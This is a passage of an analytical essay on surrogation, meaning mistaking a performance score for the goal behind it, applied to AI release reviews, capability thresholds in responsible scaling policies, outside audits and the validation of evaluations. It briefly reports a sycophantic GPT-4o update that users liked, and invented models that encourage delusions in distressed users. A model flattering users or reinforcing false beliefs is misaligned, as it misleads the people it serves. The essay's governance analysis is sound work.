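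Participants would know that no real release depended on their judgments, and some might be more careful than usual because their employer was watching. Both would affect all the groups, so comparing the groups should still be valid, though the difference between them might be larger or smaller than in a real review. The developer should also collect individual judgments before any group discussion. Otherwise one persuasive colleague could change ten answers, and 160 people would provide far less information than the calculation assumes.

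## When is it better to steer by the number?

Some executives want their staff to follow a measure without thinking much about the goal behind it. Some organizations use numbers because judgment alone overlooks part of the work, or to hold themselves to a decision they may later be tempted to reverse. An AI company that distrusted every safety metric would lose these benefits.

### Executives who want surrogation

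*Synthesizing enterprise data to strategically align performance* (Reinking, Arnold and Sutton, 2020) reports on interviews with 27 executives and mid-level managers about their companies' dashboards. It concludes that executives design dashboards intending to cause surrogation. *The Diffusion Of Digital Dashboards* (Reinking, 2013), an earlier account of the interviews, quotes the executives' reasons.

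A manager at a multinational financial firm doubted that an office clerk in Japan would care about a strategy "hatched in New York". But the clerk does care about stamping a trade ticket correctly, because mistakes lower the clerk's own score. Fewer mistakes also reduce costs, which was the aim of the strategy. In a similar example from Reinking, executives may argue at length about what makes a loan sound, but a lending manager only has to check how many times a borrower's earnings cover the interest.

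Some of these executives also decided which measures appeared on the dashboard and let managers change little or nothing. One thought that software companies oversell flexibility and that it "actually causes more problems". (*Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) describes an experiment on the opposite idea, that flexible measures might make people less likely to surrogate.)

Choi and colleagues partly agree with the executives. In a passage Reinking quotes, they allow that surrogation may do no harm among low-level employees who make no strategic decisions. Reinking thinks it also helps much further up the hierarchy.

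The clerk may not be surrogating at all. People can't lose sight of a strategy that nobody explained to them, and a clerk who stamps tickets correctly may just be doing the job. The arrangement works because somebody else keeps the goal in mind and changes the measure when it no longer fits. If the executives in New York also came to see ticket errors as the whole strategy, nobody would be left to change the measure.

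The evidence that intentional surrogation helps is weak, because it consists of managers' opinions. *Synthesizing Enterprise Data Through Digital Dashboards to Strategically Align Performance* (Reinking, Arnold and Sutton, 2020) reports a follow-up survey of 323 middle and upper-level managers, who thought dashboards with tailored measures improved both their own performance and their organization's. But a manager who has mistaken a score for the goal will sincerely report better performance whenever the score rises, so the survey would give much the same result whether surrogation helped the company or only made its managers feel successful.

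In the interviews, the reported benefit also depended on managers' belief that the measures fitted the strategy, and on the quality of the dashboard and its information. Only about 40% of the cases in Reinking's dissertation used measures that executives had tied to strategy.

In an AI company, the closest equivalent to the clerk might be an engineer who has to answer every report of abuse within an hour. The engineer can follow that target without a theory of safety, but a release reviewer needs one, because the reviewer's job includes judging whether a low rate of harmful replies means a model is safe.

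### A bank that showed managers the profits

A field experiment at a German retail bank with more than 250 branches provides better evidence, because it measured profits rather than opinions. *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Manthei and Sliwka, 2018) analyses the results. Each branch earned a bonus pool if it met a profit target, and the branch manager divided the pool among the staff. Managers had no figures for individual employees, so they relied on their impressions.

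In July 2003 the bank gave the managers of 23 branches a figure for each employee's contribution to profit. The bank had chosen these at random from groups of similar branches. The managers had to set individual targets and take the results into account when they divided the bonus, but they could still use their own judgment.

Over the next six months, profits in the 23 branches were about 2% higher than they would otherwise have been. With so few branches, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.8%. In the largest fifth of branches, the gain was more than 5%. Employees also arranged about 10% more appointments with customers. The figures came from software the bank already had, so the extra profit cost almost nothing.

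The gain came from products that managers had probably been neglecting. Profits from investment products rose by about 18%, while profits from loans, the bank's main business, hardly changed. Manthei and Sliwka explain this with a model of a manager who wants to assess people accurately but has limited time. The manager spends most of that time watching the most profitable work. If an employee does better at some task, the share of the improvement that shows up in the manager's assessment is

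t × V / (t × V + N)

where t is the time spent watching that task, V is how much performance naturally varies, and N is the noise in a single observation. Suppose N is four times V. If the manager spends 16 hours watching loans and one hour watching investment products, the share is 16/20 for loans and 1/5 for investments. An employee who brings in an extra €100 gets credit for €80 if it comes from loans, but only €20 if it comes from investments. With exact figures, the employee gets credit for the full €100 in both cases.

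A good argument for metrics is that anyone with too much to watch will neglect something, even a manager who is neither foolish nor biased. A safety lead who relies on impressions will probably pay most attention to the hazards that colleagues talk about, and a count of failures in a category they rarely discuss could correct that.

The bank's experiment had side effects too. In branches with six or fewer employees, profits from investment products rose by about 28%, but profits from loans fell by almost 3% and total profit didn't improve. Staff there sold all the products, so spending more time on investments left less for loans. Manthei and Sliwka also think that some staff held back sales until the individual figures began to count in July. Employees began to arrange more appointments in May, when they heard about the new system, but profits rose only in July. Delayed sales can't explain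 the whole gain, since the estimated effect was about as large in the last three months of the year.

The experiment also doesn't show that numbers should replace judgment, since the managers had both. It didn't measure whether customers were better off. Staff could have sold people investments that were too risky for them, and six months may be too short for that to show up in profits. The bank did watch cancellation rates, and later extended the system to all its branches.

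### What makes a measure good enough to follow?

The bank's figure worked well partly because it measured profit, which was what the bank wanted. Manthei and Sliwka mention a study of Chinese factories that used a less suitable measure. Workers paid by the piece made more goods, but of significantly lower quality.

Gibbons and Kaplan describe an economic model that makes the idea of a suitable measure more exact. A worker divides effort between two activities, a₁ and a₂. The value to the organization is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and the measure records g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, each with some random error added. The best bonus per point on the measure is then

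b* = (F / G) × cos θ

F and G are the lengths of the arrows (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), and θ is the angle between them. If the measure rewards the two activities in the same proportions as the organization values them, the arrows point the same way and cos θ is 1. As the proportions diverge, cos θ falls and the best bonus shrinks.

If the cost of each activity to the worker rises with the square of the effort, it also follows that the best bonus achieves a share of cos² θ of the greatest possible gain. Here are some invented examples for a safety team:

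| Value of the two activities | What the measure rewards | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts and long conversations matter equally | Both equally | 100% |
| Short prompts and long conversations matter equally | Short prompts only | 50% |
| Long conversations matter three times as much | Short prompts only | 10% |
| Refusing harmful requests helps, and refusing harmless ones does equal damage | All refusals equally | 0% |

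In the last case the best bonus is zero, because every gain from the measure comes with an equal loss.

The model assumes that people do nothing useful without a bonus, which is pessimistic. Many safety researchers would work on long conversations anyway, so a bonus that achieves half the possible gain could be worse than none. The model also leaves out surrogation, which makes it optimistic. Its workers respond to pay but never change their minds about what matters. In practice, a team could drift toward short prompts even if nobody paid it to.

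### Tying oneself to the mast

Some numbers are useful because they are hard to argue with. Several companies that train the most capable AI models have safety policies with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back until they are in place.

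The developer sets the threshold before anyone has a launch date to defend, so that it binds the team once there is pressure to launch. A team that decides case by case can always find a reason to make an exception for a particular model, though the reason is sometimes good.

Suppose that 100 models exceed a developer's limit over the years. Eighty of them would cause serious harm, and the other 20 are false alarms. These are the invented results of three ways to decide:

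| | Harmful models released | Sound models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the limit | 0 | 20 |
| Allow exceptions, with no pressure to launch | 2 | 5 |
| Allow exceptions, under pressure to launch | 40 | 1 |

Without pressure, allowing exceptions avoids 15 needless delays but leads to two harmful releases, which is worthwhile unless a harmful release is more than 7.5 times as bad as a delay. Under pressure, allowing exceptions avoids 19 delays but leads to 40 harmful releases, which is worthwhile only if a harmful release is less than half as bad as a delay. The same people with the same evidence should therefore allow themselves exceptions in calm conditions and follow the rule when they are desperate to launch, though they may not be good at noticing when they are desperate.

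### Can a company bind itself?

A threshold only binds a developer that can't easily rewrite it. Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" and the new system as more flexible responses.

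Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons for the new approach. The first is that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on. The second is that the company can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, and admits that they may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

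People disagree about how firm the old commitment was. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had privately described the policy as an explicit commitment. A critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the commitments the company abandoned include a promise not to go ahead if that would be dangerous.

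Anthropic's argument about rivals may be right, but a company that had simply given in to competition would make the same argument, so we can't tell from the revision which happened. Either way, the revision shows that a company can loosen a voluntary threshold just when keeping it would hurt its business. The policy's changelog lists five versions between February and July 2026, though some of those changes may have been minor.

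A fixed test can also fail through no one's fault. If a developer uses a set of tasks to show that its models lack some dangerous ability, and a new model completes all of them, the test is saturated: it can't distinguish a slightly capable model from a very dangerous one. The developer can then treat the threshold as crossed or argue that the tasks were too easy. The tasks may well have been too easy, but the developer also benefits from saying so. To bind itself, a developer would have to decide beforehand that a saturated test counts as a crossed threshold until it has a harder test.

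A developer can't quietly rewrite a threshold that a regulator enforces. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to recognize the limits of voluntary restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold?

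In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It decided this by judgment, before the observed numbers were conclusive. One way to meet the threshold is for a model to become capable of replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" that the pace of AI progress has doubled, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

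Doubling here means as much progress in one year as the old pace would have brought in two. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic reached its decision. The company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The independent evaluator METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. On November 5, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an outside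 analysis which found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

An observed factor of 1.97 would not have triggered a rule that required 2, yet the two figures are practically the same. In the policy's example, 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure), the chance that the true factor was above 2 would be roughly 44%. The observed number also arrives late, because a benchmark score reflects research finished months earlier. Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

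Here, judgment was more cautious than a strict reading of the number would have been. This is some evidence against the idea that judgment always gives way to commercial pressure, but it is weak because the decision didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. The company's plans at this threshold include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for problems, doing ambitious security research, and systematically checking its models' behaviour. These take effort but cost much less than a cancelled launch. A company that is selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose a risk, and perhaps commercial reasons to let investors know how fast it is moving.

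Outsiders can't check the decision either. According to Zinner, Anthropic didn't disclose in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and its redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. If Anthropic had expected less acceleration and concluded that it had not met the threshold, the public would have been no better able to judge whether that conclusion was right.

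### When should the number win?

Following a number is safest when results come back quickly, the number is closely linked to the harm, a false alarm does little damage, and people will be strongly tempted to make an exception. A rule for withdrawing a new model could meet all four conditions. Suppose a developer first releases a model to a small share of its users and checks 100,000 of their conversations, chosen at random, for serious harm. It agrees in advance to restore the old model if the checks find four or more cases.

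If the new model causes serious harm in one conversation per 100,000, a team following the rule will withdraw it by mistake only about 2% of the time, and users will go back to the old model for a few days. If it causes serious harm in six per 100,000, the team will withdraw it about 85% of the time. With the rule in place, the team doesn't have to debate the decision during the launch.

The number's close link to harm matters most. If OpenAI had used a rule like this for its GPT-4o update but based it on thumbs-up ratings, the company would probably have kept the sycophantic model, because users seemed to like it.

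Thresholds for catastrophic abilities meet fewer of the conditions. A developer can't wait for feedback from a catastrophe, and nobody knows exactly how a test score relates to the chance of one. But the temptation to make an exception is strong, and missing a real danger would be far worse than adding safeguards too early. This favours adding the safeguards without further argument when a model crosses the threshold, but not concluding that a model below it is safe.

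A company can then use its judgment to add safeguards early, as Anthropic did in November, but not to waive them. Anthropic's own rule still leaves room to waive them, because even an observed doubling counts only if the company also finds it plausible that automation is a substantial cause.

BP used its injury rate the opposite way before the Texas City explosion, taking a low number as a sign that the refinery was safe. The invented developer's release team did the same with model A. A one-way limit of 0.3% would have stopped model B but would not have cleared model A, and the team would still have had to deal with the testers' report.

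## Which design choices reduce the effect?

When a limit leaves the decision to people, a company can arrange the review so that they are less likely to mistake the score for safety, an error called surrogation. Accounting researchers have tested a few such arrangements in experiments that looked for surrogation itself. Others are supported only by case studies or by experiments that measured something else. Most safeguards proposed specifically for AI come without any test of whether they reduce surrogation.

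### Keep the score out of people's pay

The best-supported choice is to keep the harmful-reply rate out of bonuses and promotions, since Choi and colleagues, Bentley, and Akinyele all found that tying pay to a number shifts decisions or beliefs toward it. One reason, according to NC State ERM Initiative's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*, a summary of Harris and Tayler's advice, is that employees often see a pay scheme more clearly than the strategy behind it.

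Keeping safety scores out of bonuses avoids only the surrogation that pay adds. The chess players in Bentley's study kept part of their bias after the reward ended, so it is probably easier to keep a new safety score out of bonuses from the start than to undo the effect of a bonus later.

For example, most new back pain gets better without a scan, so US health plans track how often doctors avoid one. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *LBP* defines the measure as the share of patients aged 18 to 75 with low back pain who had no X-ray, MRI or CT scan within 28 days of the diagnosis. A higher score counts as better care.

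Suppose that 5 of every 100 patients in the measure need an early scan. A clinic that scans only those five scores 95%, while one that scans nobody scores 100% and leaves five people without a scan they need, one of whom might have a spinal infection. If doctors' bonuses depended on the score, some might also book doubtful cases for day 29.

Harris and Tayler illustrated their advice with back-pain care at Intermountain Healthcare, a health system based in Utah. Intermountain has since studied why its clinicians do or don't follow the guidelines. *Guideline concordant care for acute low back pain* (Minick, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) combines quantitative and qualitative evidence on that question. The study is an example of investigating the behavior behind a measure, but it doesn't test the effect of pay, so the case for a looser link between pay and measures still rests on the laboratory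 experiments.

Dropping the bonus weakens motivation for dull but useful work. At the German retail bank, managers had to consider individual profit figures when they divided the bonus, and profits rose. A developer could copy the discretion in that arrangement by letting a manager judge an engineer's safety work as a whole, with the rate as one of several pieces of information. Some engineers would then complain, perhaps rightly, of favouritism.

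### Use several measures that can disagree

There was also less surrogation in the 2012 experiments when pay depended on several measures of a goal. This result is most useful to a developer that insists on a safety bonus.

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends using several metrics without combining them into one score, partly because several measures are harder to game. It gives the example of the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including mentoring, quality of work and client service. Wells Fargo also adopted a range of customer measures after its scandal, according to the NC State ERM Initiative. Neither case shows that people became less likely to confuse the measures with the goal.

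Extra measures add little if their errors are strongly correlated. Suppose a developer runs four tests whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 because all four use short prompts. Averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging about 1.2 tests with uncorrelated errors would (4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8)). The developer would learn more from one test with long conversations, or from a count of the expert testers' unresolved findings.

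Every measure also takes staff time and produces false alarms. If each one wrongly flags 5% of sound models, independently of the others, five measures together will flag 23% of sound models. Twenty will flag 64%, and reviewers will soon learn to ignore the flags. Four or five measures of different kinds are probably better than a long list.

### Have the boss read the reasons

Bentley's chess players bet much as before when their boss read their explanations, but their bets shifted toward the piece count when the boss didn't. So someone whose opinion matters to the writer has to read the explanations.

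In a release review, each reviewer could write half a page on which model is safer for users and why, and whoever judges that reviewer's work would read it before the decision. A reviewer who distrusts the score could then act on that distrust without looking reckless. A form that is archived without being read would be more like the unread explanations in the chess experiment.

The reading might take an executive ten minutes per release. A more serious drawback is that a fluent writer can make a bad decision sound sensible. But unlike the bosses in the chess experiment, a head of safety can check the writing against a few of the conversations the reviewer cites.

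### Let reviewers choose the goal

Companies that involve managers in strategy usually have them discuss the options and then help pick one. In a 2013 experiment, Choi and colleagues separated these two activities. Managers who chose the strategy surrogated less. Discussing the options had no detectable effect on its own, which surprised the researchers.

They conclude that taking part in the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient for reducing surrogation. "Necessary" is too strong as a general claim, because using several measures or giving explanations also reduced surrogation in experiments that didn't depend on people choosing a strategy. The word is fair if it means that discussion is no substitute for choice, although deliberation may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

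Cognitive dissonance could explain why choosing the goal helps. A reviewer who has chosen "protect people in distress" as the aim of a release has that choice to defend, as well as a record of good scores.

A workshop where staff discuss safety and executives then decide is closer to the condition that didn't work. To copy the condition that worked, the developer would have to let its reviewers make a real decision, such as whether the next release should concentrate on preventing deliberate misuse or on protecting vulnerable users. They should choose before anyone has seen the scores. Otherwise they could pick the goal on which their favourite model does best.

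Executives give up some control when they let reviewers choose the goals. Reviewers might choose a goal that the board dislikes, and a product manager with a launch date has a motive to choose an easy one. The law also fixes some goals. Executives could compromise by setting minimum requirements and letting reviewers choose the priorities beyond them, but nobody knows whether such a limited choice would have the same effect. The team would also have to repeat the choice from time to time, because new reviewers won't have taken part in it.

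### Let people change the measures

*Reducing Strategy Surrogation* describes an experiment in which managers made decisions about new products. The researchers varied whether the performance measurement system was flexible and how fast the business environment changed. Flexibility reduced surrogation when the environment was more dynamic and when choosing one investment meant giving up another.

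UNSW BusinessThink gives the example of a car company that measures innovation by counting the new features in each model. If customers start to care more about after-sale service, managers with a flexible system can add a measure for it. The researchers think flexibility works because it leads managers to ask whether their measures still fit the strategy, which requires thinking of the two as separate.

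AI developers seem to meet both conditions. People find new uses for chatbots within months, and a team that releases model A gives up the chance to release model B. Reviewers could begin a release review by asking which harms the company has learned about since it chose its measures, then add a test for one of them the same week.

Changing the prompts or measures makes trends harder to read. If half of the prompts are new, a rise in the failure rate from 0.2% in March to 0.3% in June doesn't show that the model got worse. A team under pressure could also drop whichever measure makes its model look bad. To prevent that, the developer could let reviewers add measures freely but require someone outside the team to approve each removal, and keep the old measure on the dashboard for another two releases.

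### Ask about users, not procedure

The effect may also depend on what reviewers have to explain. *Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making* (He, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which participants assessed a subsidiary of a company. Some knew that an evaluator would judge them on their written account of how they had carried out the task, while others knew that the evaluator would look at how their conclusions served the organization's objectives.

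In one experiment, participants saw the same financial results in different formats, comparable to "5,000 thousand dollars" and "5 million dollars". Participants evaluated on procedure estimated higher profits when the format used larger numbers. For those evaluated on objectives, the format made no statistically detectable difference.

In the other experiment, net income was the same in every version, but it came mainly from lasting sources in one and was boosted by temporary sources in another. Participants who had to write about objectives rated the prospects of the company with lasting income more highly. Those who had to write about procedure distinguished less between the two.

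Neither experiment tested surrogation, because participants never had to choose between a measure and the goal it stood for. But those who wrote about procedure focused on a prominent number and overlooked less visible facts, which is a closely related mistake. A release team could do the same. Model A's rate of 0.2% is equal to 2,000 harmful replies per million, though the second figure sounds much worse.

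The finding also suggests that a written explanation could backfire if the form directs attention to procedure, with a question such as "Did you complete every required test?" Asking "How would this release affect the people who use the model?" directs attention to the goal, but the answers are harder to mark fairly, since a thoughtful reviewer can still turn out to be wrong.

### Talk about problems every two weeks

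Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang (2021), in *Talking about Performance or Paying for it*, tested regular review conversations in 224 stores of a German discount supermarket chain. The chain was the same as in their experiment with the profit metric, but the region was different. They randomly assigned store managers to receive a profit bonus, review conversations, both or neither. Managers in all four groups received training on the profit metric.

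Every second week, managers told their supervisors what they had done to raise profits and what they planned to do next. These conversations increased profits by about 7%. A bonus alone produced no significant increase, and the conversations had no benefit when managers also had the bonus.

The bonus may have done damage because it discouraged managers from raising problems. In the supervisors' notes, managers without a bonus brought up nearly three times as many problems per conversation as those with one. Among managers with a bonus, 60.3% mentioned no problems in any meeting, compared with 22.2% of those without one. Manthei and colleagues suggest that managers with a bonus worried about looking selfish if they asked for help. In stores where the conversations did cover problems, the bonus did no damage. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because managers who admit to problems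 may differ from others in many ways.

A developer could have each release team hold similar conversations with a safety lead, starting with unsolved problems. With ten teams and half-hour meetings, this would take the lead 130 hours a year. If the supermarket result carries over, a bonus for a low harmful-reply rate could keep teams from mentioning the problems the meetings are meant to discuss.

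The researchers measured profit but not surrogation, and profit was close to what the retailer wanted. Fortnightly meetings about a harmful-reply rate might instead convince everybody that the rate is what matters. To avoid this, the safety lead would have to ask about harm to users and discuss the rate only where it is relevant.

### Company values and slower thought

FM Magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* describes two case studies from the medical device industry. One company opened its formal events with its mission of improving patients' lives and showed videos of patients at staff meetings. Its managers talked about defects as risks to people who were already sick, and saw cost targets as a way to reach patients who couldn't otherwise afford the products.

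At the other company, the official values meant little to managers. Local leaders instead stressed that the site had to stay competitive to protect jobs. Something similar could happen at an AI developer whose safety statement is too vague to guide anyone. Its staff might interpret every number in light of the race against a rival.

These case studies drew on interviews and didn't measure surrogation. In Akinyele's water plant experiment, a description of the city council's culture had no detectable effect. Still, a release team could spend the first five minutes of a review on a real case in which a model harmed someone. It should choose a different kind of harm each time, since one vivid story could distract reviewers from everything else.

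The evidence for slower thought is also indirect, because the brain-imaging study found only a correlation between slower thought and less surrogation. It is a reasonable guess that sleeping on the scores before voting would help, and doing so does little harm if the launch can wait a day.

A short list of questions can also make people pause. University of Utah Health's *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Purpose* suggests that teams ask whether the people who carry out a strategy help form it, whether they use multiple metrics, and how closely they link metrics to incentives. The article reports no results from asking these questions.

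### List what nobody has measured

In *Measure*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organizations that build or use AI to document which risks they will not or cannot measure and why, and which metrics they considered but didn't use. It also recommends that they regularly check whether their metrics are still appropriate, compare a system's performance before and after release, and involve experts who weren't the system's front-line developers. NIST is revising the framework behind this guidance.

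The list of unmeasured risks is the most promising part for the invented developer. The dashboard could show "Not tested: long conversations with people in distress" beside the 0.2%. Attribute substitution is most likely when nothing interrupts it, and that line might interrupt it as people read the score. The developer could test this by adding a fifth group to its mock release reviews and showing that group one headline score and a list of gaps.

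Such a list can include only gaps that somebody knows about, so it would help less with a harm that nobody has imagined. It might have been enough before the GPT-4o update, since some OpenAI researchers were already studying problems related to sycophancy.

The list could also grow too long to be useful. If it has 60 entries, reviewers will skip it, and the company may still report that 100% of its releases include a list. Showing the three most serious gaps on the first screen, each with the name of a person responsible, would help. Lawyers may object to any list, because a record of known and untested risks could become evidence in a lawsuit.

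### Does a better score predict less harm?

Developers often check an automated test by comparing its verdicts with those of human judges. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, argues that a release decision also requires knowing whether past updates that improved the score improved outcomes for users. Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug improves a blood test result, because the drug may not extend patients' lives even if patients with better results live longer.

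Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proposes starting with a log of similar past updates. For each one, the developer records the change in the offline score, x, and the change in the outcome after release, y. From the log, it estimates the chance that a new update with a given x will fail to improve the outcome:

P(y ≤ 0 | x)

If this chance is at most some limit, such as 10%, the developer can release the update based on the score alone. If the chance of an improvement is at most 10%, the developer drops the update. In all other cases, it runs an A/B test.

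In Schultzberg's example of a customer-support chatbot, changes in the score explain 60% of the variation in outcomes, which is a fairly strong link. Even so, an update has to raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points to skip the A/B test. About 14% of updates do, and 6% are bad enough to drop without a test, so the other 80% still need one.

Two kinds of error can make a log misleading. Random noise in the scores and outcomes makes the link between them look weaker, so the 60% in the example would look like 24% without a correction. An AI judge that treats the old and new versions differently can be even more misleading. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the judge is 3 percentage points less likely to recognize a good reply when it comes from the new version, which makes a real gain of 2 points look like a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more test questions would make the estimate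 more precise but would not remove this bias.

Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 headline changes tested by the website Upworthy. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Changes in the rating explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. Under the method, a headline could skip the A/B test only if its rating rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so none qualified. The weak link is unsurprising, because clear headlines aren't always tempting. A developer has a similar mismatch if it tests short prompts but worries about long conversations.

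A developer that stops running A/B tests on updates with good scores also stops learning whether good scores still lead to good outcomes. Schultzberg therefore recommends continuing to test a random share of these updates. If 40 updates a year qualify for release on their scores and a quarter of them make things worse, a developer that tests four at random has about a 30% chance of finding no bad ones. If it tests 12, the chance is about 1.5%.

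A safety test must be checked against actual harm, not user approval. Users in OpenAI's A/B tests liked the sycophantic update, so a comparison with their preferences would have supported the wrong decision. A developer could instead have experts read random conversations from before and after each release. This is expensive, raises privacy concerns, and won't reveal disasters too rare to appear in the sample. Releasing a model that looks dangerous just to check the test would also be wrong, but expert testers can examine rejected models privately.

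### Written accounts can mislead too

Thomas and Uminsky also recommend combining metrics with qualitative accounts and involving the people whom a system affects most. They mention England's emergency departments, which had a target for waiting times in the 2000s. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were. Anyone who relied on the official figures would have missed a problem that patients knew about.

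OpenAI made a similar promise after the GPT-4o update, saying that qualitative evidence could block a launch. This helps only if the testers' accounts are reliable. Testers tend to write up their most striking conversations, and reviewers can't tell from 20 alarming transcripts whether a model fails once in ten conversations or once in 10,000. Reviewers should therefore see some randomly chosen conversations along with the testers' summary.

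A long written assessment can still reach the wrong overall conclusion. In November 2026, METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report concluded that the company had understated how much its AI development was accelerating. A reader who trusted the report would have underestimated the acceleration. METR was better able to judge because it had seen the unredacted version. The understatement doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic was surrogating or being dishonest, since acceleration is hard to measure.

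### Bring in outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors this kind of access to the leading developers. The auditors would verify a company's safety claims using non-public information, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They could set their own metrics and criteria as well as check the company's. An auditor who only recalculated model A's harmful-reply rate would confirm that it was 0.2% and miss the distressed users.

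The proposal describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two aren't feasible yet. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their findings hold, so an audit would lapse once the company had changed the model too much.

Outsiders have no past releases to defend and no launch bonus to earn, which should protect them from some of the pressures on a release team. They can still fall into attribute substitution, judging safety by something easier to assess. The US workplace safety regulator also concentrated on injury rates before the Texas City explosion. Buyers could then make the same mistake, since a label such as "assurance level 2" is even easier to confuse with safety than a harmful-reply rate is.

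Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise, and they want a separate body to oversee the auditors. Audits also cost money, may delay releases, and put trade secrets at risk. An auditor whose income comes from the company has a reason to be lenient. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and might benefit from more auditing. The paper proposes audits but does not test whether they work.

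### Models A and B again

Suppose the invented developer adopts the five choices supported by experiments on surrogation. Nobody's pay depends on the harmful-reply rate. Before they see any scores, the reviewers decide that this release should prioritize vulnerable users. They read the testers' report, notice that no measure covers long conversations with people in distress, and ask for one that does.

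The testers hold 200 such conversations with each model. A encourages false beliefs in 30 of them (15%), and B in 6 (3%). To weigh this against the harmful-reply rate, the reviewers also need to know how often each kind of conversation occurs. They estimate that out of a million conversations, 10,000 resemble the test prompts and 1,000 involve a person in distress:

| Expected harmful conversations per million | Model A | Model B |
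|---|---|---|
| Similar to the test prompts | 20 | 50 |
| With a person in distress | 150 | 30 |
| Total | 170 | 80 |

On these figures, B does less harm. But if only 100 conversations in a million involve a person in distress, A does less harm, with a total of 35 to B's 53. The models tie at 250 in a million. The reviewers therefore have reason to check how many distressed people use the product before they vote.

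The totals also count every harm equally, so the reviewers still have to decide whether giving usable instructions for making a poison is worse than encouraging a delusion. They might reasonably release neither model until engineers have fixed A. Each reviewer explains their decision in writing to the head of safety.

Nobody has tested the five choices together. In the supermarket experiment, adding a bonus to the conversations wiped out their benefit, so a developer shouldn't assume that the effects add up. Each choice also leaves some failures in place:

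| Design choice | What changes in the review | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No pay for a low rate | Reviewers lose no bonus by choosing B | The rate still comes to mind first, and the launch date still matters |
| Several measures | Results for distressed users appear beside the rate | None of the tests covers the next hazard |
| Explanations that the head of safety reads | A reviewer can defend the model with the worse rate | A persuasive explanation is wrong |
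| Reviewers choose the priority | The testers' finding concerns a goal that the reviewers picked | They pick the wrong priority |
| Measures can change | The team adds a test before it decides | The team adds a test that suits its favourite model |

None of this would help if the testers filed their report a week after the review, as they did in one version of the story. To handle that case, the developer needs a simpler rule that nobody votes until the testers have reported.
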